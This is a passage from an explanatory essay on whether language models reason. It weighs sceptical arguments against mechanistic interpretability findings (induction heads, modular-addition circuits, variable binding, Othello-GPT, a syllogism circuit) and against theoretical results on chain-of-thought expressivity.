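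Floridi and colleagues say that the explanations language models produce have an "abductive appearance" and a "stochastic core". The model reproduces the form of explanations people have written, with hypotheses, reasons and a verdict, because that form is the probable continuation. In their view, it doesn't compare the hypotheses or check them against anything. As evidence, they note that models invent plausible-sounding studies and medical syndromes, and tend to offer an explanation when a careful person would say that she needs more information.

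These errors show that a model can produce the form of an explanation without doing the checking that should lie behind it, but they don't show that models never check. The two sample dialogues that Floridi and colleagues wrote for the paper can't settle the question, because a model that weighed the hypotheses and a model that imitated the weighing could both have produced them. To explain why the model in the car example isn't reasoning, the paper says that the model strings together probable sentences, which is the training-task argument again.

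Their view is also hard to refute. If a model outperforms people on a reasoning test, they suggest that its training data included similar problems, and if it fails, they take this as a sign that it never understood. The view becomes testable when they predict that a model will fail if the format of a familiar problem changes.

Floridi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a model generating text has no outside source of correction unless someone connects it to one. But reinforcement learning with checkable answers supplies such correction during training, and a model may learn from it to prefer explanations that turn out to be right.

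### A language model as a Markov kernel

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the sceptical argument mathematically. In a *Markov process*, the next state depends only on the present state. A language model fits this description if its state is the text in its context. With a vocabulary $V$ and a context of at most $L$ tokens, the number of possible states is finite. The model is then a *Markov kernel* $\kappa$, which gives the probability $\kappa(y \mid x)$ of each possible next token $y$ after a context $x$.

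Højer uses this description to say what logical behaviour would look like from the outside, and he proposes two measures. One looks at how far the predictions move when someone rewords the context without changing its logic. If $t$ is such a rewording, the shift is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, and $\varepsilon_T$ is an upper limit on it for all the allowed rewordings:

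$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in V}\left|\kappa(y \mid x) - \kappa(y \mid t(x))\right| \le \varepsilon_T$$

Suppose a model has read the two wug sentences and the beginning of an answer, "It", and gives "floats" a probability of 0.9, "sinks" 0.06, and all other tokens together 0.04. Swapping the two sentences changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we treat the other tokens as one, the differences are 0.2, 0.14 and 0.06, and half their sum is 0.2. So $\varepsilon_T$ is at least 0.2 for this model, although a perfectly logical model would ignore the order.

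The other measure concerns a rule $r$, such as modus ponens. Whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by the rule, the model should give $y$ a high probability:

$$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the largest shortfall the model ever shows. In the example it is at least 0.3, because the probability of "floats" fell to 0.7 after the reordering.

Højer argues that nothing in a language model's training forces either number to be small. The loss rewards the model for matching the training text, so at most it "loosely" enforces strong regularities in the data. The model's predictions will tend to be logical where the text is logical, but this isn't guaranteed. He concludes that the models don't reason in the usual sense of thinking logically and systematically. He would call what they do "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from data.

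The Markov description can't support that conclusion by itself, because it also fits any computer with finite memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs without outside input, each state determines the next, so it is a Markov process in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. A computer running a program that applies modus ponens without error also fits this description, so being a finite Markov process doesn't rule out following a logical procedure.

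Højer could answer that a programmer built the rule into that program, whereas nobody built one into a language model. That is true, and it is a good reason not to rely on a model to be logically consistent. But a model may still have a rule even though nothing guarantees it. Schooling doesn't guarantee that a child will learn to add, yet many children do. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind can contain a rule and break it most of the time. Højer's grounds would exclude language models only if reasoning required guaranteed consistency, and that requirement would also exclude people.

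The two measures also don't count the times when a model draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. A model that used the copying trick, repeating whatever comes after the comma in an "if" sentence, would therefore score a perfect zero on both as long as the rewordings left that sentence alone. But a flawless reasoner could score badly. If the prompt adds that heavy wugs sing and that this wug is heavy, both "floats" and "sings" follow, and they can't both have a probability above one half.

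Højer grants that the measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. A kernel specifies which outputs follow which contexts, but not how the system gets from one to the other. A table of stored answers and a program that applies logical rules could have the same kernel.

### Block's lookup table

The same gap affects the argument from performance, and its careful defenders don't treat good answers as proof. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, quote Stevan Harnad's example of a pen-pal. After a lifetime of letters, we would know that our pen-pal had a mind without meeting them, and it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally good letters just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should credit a convincing conversation partner with undemanding mental states, such as beliefs, unless we find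 evidence against it.

One kind of evidence against it would be discovering that the partner was Ned Block's lookup machine, now known as Blockhead. In Block's story, a large team of programmers spends a very long time filling the machine's lookup table with a good reply to everything a person might say at every point in a conversation. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an intelligent adult's.

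Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent. The thinking was done earlier by the people who filled in its lookup table. If that is right, behaving like a reasoner doesn't guarantee reasoning. Blockhead also doesn't meet the computational definitions of reasoning, because each entry in its table works only for one particular conversation. It counts as reasoning only if "reasoning" just means getting the right answers to a certain type of problem.

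Nobody could build Blockhead, and the reason also shows that a language model isn't one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, about $10^{70}$ would remain. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different sequences of that length. Almost any long conversation will therefore soon produce a sequence that does not appear in the training text, and the model has to produce the next token without a stored entry for that context.

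### How much a model can memorise

A model might still store much of what it read and answer from the nearest passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store. They count a text as memorised to the extent that it can be compressed further with the model's help. This measure alone would also count things that a model can work out, such as the value of $2^{100}$, which it may have calculated. So they first trained models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise.

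Morris and colleagues trained models of different sizes on increasing numbers of random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. The amount memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

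Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar test with random data. The ceiling evidently depends on the model and the method. Morris and colleagues say their figure is a lower bound, because a trained model may not store the data as efficiently as possible.

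The exact figure hardly matters for the comparison with Blockhead. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. They measured this rate on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it here is an extrapolation. But the model's entire file, at about 32 gigabytes, holds only about one bit for every 60 tokens. Storing even a text in which every token was a choice between two equally likely options would take one bit per token.

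In the experiments with real text, models trained on small sets memorised individual passages and could always complete one from its first 32 tokens. The models' predictions on unseen text began to improve only when the training set exceeded their capacity, possibly because a model that cannot store every passage has to store what the passages have in common. Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training text hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

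Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their training text, however, whereas commercial training text contains many copies of famous passages. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits, including one by the *New York Times*, that document models reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text. A model that can't memorise everything may still have memorised the answer to a particular exam question, so a correct answer to a published question is weak evidence of reasoning.

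Success on large numbers of new problems is more informative because models have limited memory and can't have stored all the answers. But "generalisation" in these experiments only means learning something that carries over to other text. That could be a logical rule, the copying trick, or a great many small associations that together usually give the right result. Changing the prompts can distinguish some of these. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would rely mainly on behaviour, because they think the current methods for looking inside models are too fragile. Still, different procedures can give the same answers on every prompt anyone has tried, and most of the definitions of reasoning depend on which procedure a model uses, so researchers have to examine how it produces its answers to apply them.

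## What models compute when they complete a pattern

Researchers can record every number inside a language model as it runs, but the numbers come without labels. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the numbers do, usually by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that causes a particular behaviour, and explaining its steps. Some of the circuits found so far do little more than copy, while others work more like a computer program.

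### Reading information out of a network

To find out whether a network represents something, researchers often start with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's *activations*, which are the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", not "cabinet". Researchers can record the activations for many sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

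That doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The sound of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but the sound doesn't turn the wheels. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes the contribution of some part of the network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. *Patching* replaces some activations with the ones the network computed for a different input. In the grammar case, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number, and the model got worse at choosing the verb.

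Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. If the model writes "is" after a plural subject because it misrepresented the subject as singular, the probe should read "singular" from the activations, and pushing the activations towards "plural" should correct the verb.

Interventions can mislead too, because removing almost any part of a network may do some general damage. Careful researchers therefore also remove a comparable part that should not matter.

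### Copying from earlier in the text

The *induction head* is the circuit closest to plain retrieval. A "head" is one of several attention units that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. As *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) illustrates, if a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head raises the probability of "sat".

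The mechanism needs two steps. Take the made-up sequence "wug dax fep wug", and treat each word as one token. In an earlier layer, a different head marks each position with the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | wug | dax | fep | wug |
| Token before it | none | wug | dax | fep |

In a later layer, the induction head works at position 4, where the current token is "wug". It compares "wug" with the bottom row and finds a match at position 2. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0. Attention turns these scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so position 2 gets

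$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} \approx 0.95$$

and the other three positions get about 0.02 each. The head then copies mostly from position 2, where the token is "dax", and the model predicts "dax". If the second token had been "blick", the same weights would have predicted "blick".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether induction heads cause learning from context in models predicting artificial token sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference.

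Induction heads develop during training without anyone designing them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed this process in simplified two-layer transformers. Three of the many directions in which the weights could change accounted for the head's appearance. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

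An induction head retrieves from the current text rather than the training data, so it works on sequences that nobody has written before. It does the same thing whatever the tokens are, so it also meets Shea's definition of a content-independent computation. On a prompt like the one about the wug, however, this amounts to the copying trick, which fails any definition of reasoning that requires a rule geared towards truth.

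### Addition on a circle

Small transformers trained on arithmetic can learn a method that is much less like copying. In *modular addition*, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers have often used a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 20 gives 7. A network could memorize the answer to every sum in its training data, but that wouldn't help it with other sums.

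Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in full how a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, gets the answer. It turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and checks which answer matches the result. On a clock with five numbers, 0 to 4, each step is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2, so 3 + 4 gives 2.

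The network has no operation for adding angles, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them by a standard identity. With $\omega$ for the size of one step,

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

and a similar identity gives the sine. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score -0.81. On a clock with 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several step sizes and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores 1 every time.

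The researchers confirmed this account by inspecting the weights and by removing particular frequencies, which correspond to the step sizes, from the network's calculation.

These networks first get the training sums right while failing on new ones. Much later, they start getting the new ones right too, apparently all at once. This delayed jump is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues showed that the underlying change is gradual. The network first memorises the training answers, then forms the rotation circuit while the memorised answers are still there, and finally loses the memorised answers.

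*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains why the change looks sudden from outside. For a while the network contains both solutions, and the memorised one adds noise that spoils the general one's answers to new sums. Training penalises large weights, which favours the general solution because it is simpler. Scores on new sums jump once the memorised solution has faded enough. The parts that produce the right answers formed earlier, but tests of the network's answers alone would have missed them.

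Different networks can find different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two, called the "Clock" and the "Pizza", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that one network can run several methods in parallel. Two networks can therefore give identical answers by different procedures, as people who favour looking inside models have argued. The Clock method also occurs outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found delayed generalisation and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

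The rotation circuit is strong evidence against the claim that networks can only interpolate between stored examples, because it applies one procedure to every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never trained on. It would satisfy an account like Buckner's, which allows general procedures over vectors. It isn't a bare inferential transition in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, because angles on a circle don't have the parts of a sentence and the rule is about numbers, not logical form. The skill is also narrow, since the network can only add on a clock of one fixed size.

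### Following a variable

Modus ponens works for any subject, real or made up, because "p" and "q" can stand for any statement. A system that applies the rule this broadly generally needs some way to temporarily assign a value to a placeholder, which computer scientists call *variable binding*. Conventional computers do this by storing the value at an address in memory. Critics have long argued that neural networks lack an equivalent unless someone builds one in.

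Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to read short programs. A program might include the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and end by asking for the value of z. The answer is 8, because z equals q, q equals b, and b is 8. Each program had 17 lines, with up to four steps between the question and the number, and included other chains of assignments that didn't affect the answer. The researchers trained the network on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

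It learned in three phases:

- At first it learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, close to chance.
- Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network had found a shortcut, which was to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program.
- Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however long the chain.

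To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different starting number, for example "b = 5" instead of "b = 8". They then copied activations from the second run into the first, one place at a time. If the network now answered 5, that place carried the number that decided the answer. In the finished network, the number appeared first at the line that sets b, then in later layers at the line that sets q, and then at the line that sets z. Particular attention heads moved it from one place to the next, and one head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the steps share a format.

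The researchers also found that the network represented numbers and variable names along separate groups of directions in its activations. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The network had in effect learned to use its activations as a memory with addresses.

Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of content-independent computation, and it is probably the best one available. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, because nobody has established that the activations have a language-like format or that the rule is robust enough to count as built in. Looking up a variable is also only one part of drawing a conclusion.

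The programs needed at most four steps, and the model's fixed number of layers prevents it from following chains of unlimited length in a single pass. In the four-step programs, the researchers could not trace the number past the second assignment or fully explain how it reached the answer.

The finished network also kept its old shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it still copied the number straight to the end, and it used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have failed. A model can therefore use both a shortcut and a rule, depending on the program, so a correct answer on an easy case is weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

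### From Dallas to Austin

Networks trained on a single artificial task are much easier to study than a model trained on the internet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial model. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

Individual units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model, using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the instruction to name a capital. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features influenced which others. Because the graph describes the second network, they tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

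One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and that the model was not just repeating a similar sentence it had memorised. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

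The researchers tested the middle step by replacing it. In the Dallas prompt, they turned off the Texas features and turned on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

However, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues say they have found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they have examined.

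Combining two facts to reach a third is plausibly inference under a computational definition that allows rich representations and rules of thumb. The evidence is weaker for the stricter definitions, because the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin could each be a learned association. The way the steps connect goes beyond association, since the second uses whichever state the first produces. Swapping in a replacement that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so this arrangement may work better for some contents than others.

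Another experiment separated the operation from its content more cleanly. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used largely the same features for smallness and for opposites, and other features to choose the language. Lindsey and colleagues could change each part independently. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the right language, even though the new features came from an English prompt. They had to apply these features at six times their normal strength, which is a reason for some caution.

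The model's addition combines memory and calculation. For 36 + 59, one route estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses a memorised table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Children memorise a table of single-digit sums too, though using one may sound like retrieval. The model's table isn't tied to the wording of arithmetic questions. For example, the model uses it to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. The entry for 6 plus 9 becomes active and helps the model predict 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

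When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from human explanations but had to develop its own method for doing them. This supports the earlier point that the reasons a model gives are weak evidence of what led to its answer. On Boghossian's definition, the experiments leave the main question open, since finding the steps doesn't show that the model takes one step to support the next.

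Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the model looks ahead. They had it write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, activating the features for a chosen word in advance made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. So a model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare a token several words ahead. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

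### Othello-GPT and its local rules

A network can contain an accurate model of a situation without using a tidy procedure to build it. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A person would look at the board to know which moves are legal.

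Othello-GPT takes a list of Othello moves, such as "E3", and predicts the next one. Li and colleagues didn't show it a board, give it the rules or tell it that the squares form a grid. After it had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

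They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Simple probes had error rates above 20%, but more complex ones got below 2% at the best layer. Because a complex probe might compute the board state itself, the researchers also tried such probes on an untrained network, where the error rate stayed around 26%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found why the simple probes had failed. The network records each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and simple probes trained on this distinction were more than 99% accurate.

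Li and colleagues edited this internal board and showed that the network uses it to predict moves. They changed the activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that can't occur in a real game, for which the network could not have memorised the legal moves.

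Othello-GPT therefore meets both of Millière and Buckner's conditions, since its activations carry information about the board and it uses that information. This shows that a system trained on token sequences can represent more than the tokens. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the layout of the board when trained on the game. But unlike a list of Othello moves, which completely determines the position on the board, no text completely determines the world it describes.

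Later work found that the network constructs its board using a large collection of local rules. According to Millière and Buckner, these rules are independent of one another and sometimes conflict. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that applies when someone has just played on A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Because the rule doesn't check who occupies the squares, it will sometimes be wrong, and other rules have to correct it.

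Singh and colleagues found that, in one layer, short rules of this kind described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They tested the rules by switching off the neurons that detect one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what the rules predict, but the network usually has other ways to get the same result.

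Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves correctly before it has finished computing the state of the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough to predict them.

The network learned many rules, each for particular squares, rather than the rule of the game. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a warning, because one might have guessed otherwise from the network's nearly perfect play and its editable board. By Shea's distinction, these rules are closer to content-specific computation, because what the network has learned about one corner doesn't apply to another.

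This pattern is weaker evidence against reasoning given how Othello-GPT is built. Flipping discs move by move would take up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks at once. A program that tests every square of a board also performs a long series of local checks. Unlike a correct program, though, Othello-GPT occasionally makes an illegal move.

### A syllogism that beliefs can disturb

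The circuit closest to textbook logic is in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary text. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave the model syllogisms with letters in place of words, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and the likely mistake is B, which follows "All A are" in the first premise.

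The model reaches the valid conclusion, C, largely by suppressing the repeated term, B. The early layers favour B, for much the same reason an induction head would. Other heads then detect that B has occurred twice, and one head in the middle of the network uses this to lower B's score. Later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the sentence, where C gets the highest score.

Kim and colleagues located the circuit by breaking the link between the premises. If the second premise becomes "All D are C", nothing connects A to C, and B is the better continuation. Patching activations between the intact and broken versions showed which heads responded to the link. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages, performance dropped. When they did the same to all the other heads instead, the remaining circuit was enough to do the task.

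The same circuit was necessary with real words, but additional attention heads now also contributed what the model had learned about the world. This matters most when the valid answer conflicts with that knowledge, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". "Blond" is the valid answer, although the second premise is false. Millière and Buckner report that the model's knowledge can override the circuit in such cases.

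Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content and carry over between types of syllogism, but that these aren't abstract logical rules. That seems right. Unlike the copying trick, the circuit depends on the relation between the premises, but suppressing a repeated word is not the same as understanding why the conclusion follows. The circuit was sufficient and necessary for the valid forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate, so the model could still be wrong up to 40% of the time on any of those forms.

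On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a model can still count as reasoning despite such interference, but the interference may keep it from following its logical procedure when the answer matters.

### What carries over to large models

Training a small network on one task puts unusually strong pressure on it to learn a general rule. Every example in the variable-tracking experiment rewarded correct binding, whereas in ordinary text a familiar association often works just as well.

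Some of the same mechanisms appear in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that sufficiently large models in two families, Pythia and LLaMA, mark a thing and its properties with a shared internal label. A model that has read who lives where can use these labels to track which person goes with which place. Other researchers found that LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, relies on only nine attention heads and one other component to retrieve the values of variables in arithmetic problems. Kim and colleagues saw similar suppression of the repeated term in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, but the contributions of individual heads became more complex as the models grew. They take this as a sign that knowledge about the world interferes more in larger models.

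The methods are a bigger obstacle to finding out what models compute than model size alone. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. They call their examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how often. Even in the successful cases, their graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

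The graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they could show what information moved between tokens but not why the model had attended to those tokens. In the experiment on opposites, the method missed a crucial interaction because it went through attention. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish this work, adds a way to trace the attention step but leaves many questions about such circuits open.

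Recent progress has mostly been in making this kind of analysis easier and applying it more widely. In 2025, Anthropic said understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features, which had been the most laborious part. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 models that process images as well as text. Computing the graph for a simple question about a picture takes about 20 minutes on one high-end chip. Anthropic said the method would have to improve to handle the chains of thought that reasoning models write, which can run to thousands of words.

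## What writing out intermediate steps adds

Most of the circuits described so far run in a single forward pass. A reasoning model may run thousands of passes before it answers. Computer scientists have proved much about what the extra passes add, but it is less clear whether the text the model writes along the way is a record of reasoning.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists swaps by position and asks which cup ends up first. A model that writes out its steps can note the row after every swap:

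| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 1 and 4 | B C D E A |

The answer is B. Each row depends only on the row above it and one new swap, so the thousandth swap is no harder than the first.

Without written steps, the model has to get from the list to the answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A longer list gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. Each token the model writes becomes input to another pass through all the layers.

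A network can save time by working on many swaps at once, but it can't just count them, because their order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B. The network can instead combine neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. This takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 rounds for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added, while the number of layers stays fixed.

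He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on nearly the same problem. Each token stood for one of 60 rearrangements of five items, and the network had to give the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements. Without written steps, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Networks that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

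Networks trained to write down only some of the running results also stayed at chance. A four-layer network can combine several rearrangements in one pass, so they may have failed because training didn't find a method that existed, rather than because of the depth limit.

### What the theorems establish

Theorists describe a forward pass as a circuit of simple gates so that they can prove limits that hold for every setting of the weights. The circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to the class *TC⁰* if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which is 1 if more than half of the gate's inputs are 1 and which makes counting easy. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026),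 essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps. For an input of *n* tokens, their results are:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can do with working memory proportional to log *n* |
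| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of *n* |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are an example, with the 120 possible rows as the states, so a number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any reasoning problem that would become solvable with only about log *n* steps, which is 10 for a list of 1,000 tokens.

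Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. Writing CoT(*t*) for the problems a transformer can solve with *t* written steps, and TIME(*t*) for those a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, they showed that

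$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde allows for some extra logarithmic factors. So a written step is worth at least one step of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can reproduce everything the transformer does with a roughly quadratic slowdown.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for a more realistic transformer that stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in *AC⁰*, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. In their experiments, writing out steps helped most in networks with few layers, on tasks such as composing permutations or repeatedly squaring a number. For modular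 addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, one layer was already enough in the simplest case.

Models can solve more problems as they are allowed to write more steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that some problems are solvable with about $n^{1.01}$ written steps but not with about *n*. The same holds if the starting number of steps is any reasonable larger amount and the exponent rises by any fixed amount. They started from a 1965 theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when given more time. Combined with the results above, that theorem shows only that models can solve more problems with $n^9$ steps than with *n*. To narrow the gap, they padded the input with meaningless symbols, a standard technique that makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length.

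These theorems have limited implications for real systems. The positive results show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs slightly non-standard versions of attention and normalisation. The negative results apply as inputs grow without limit, so a model with many layers may still handle every list of swaps that anyone gives it. The theorems do refute the claim that generating one token at a time confines a transformer to shallow computation, because a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle run any algorithm.

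### The assumption behind the impossibility claim

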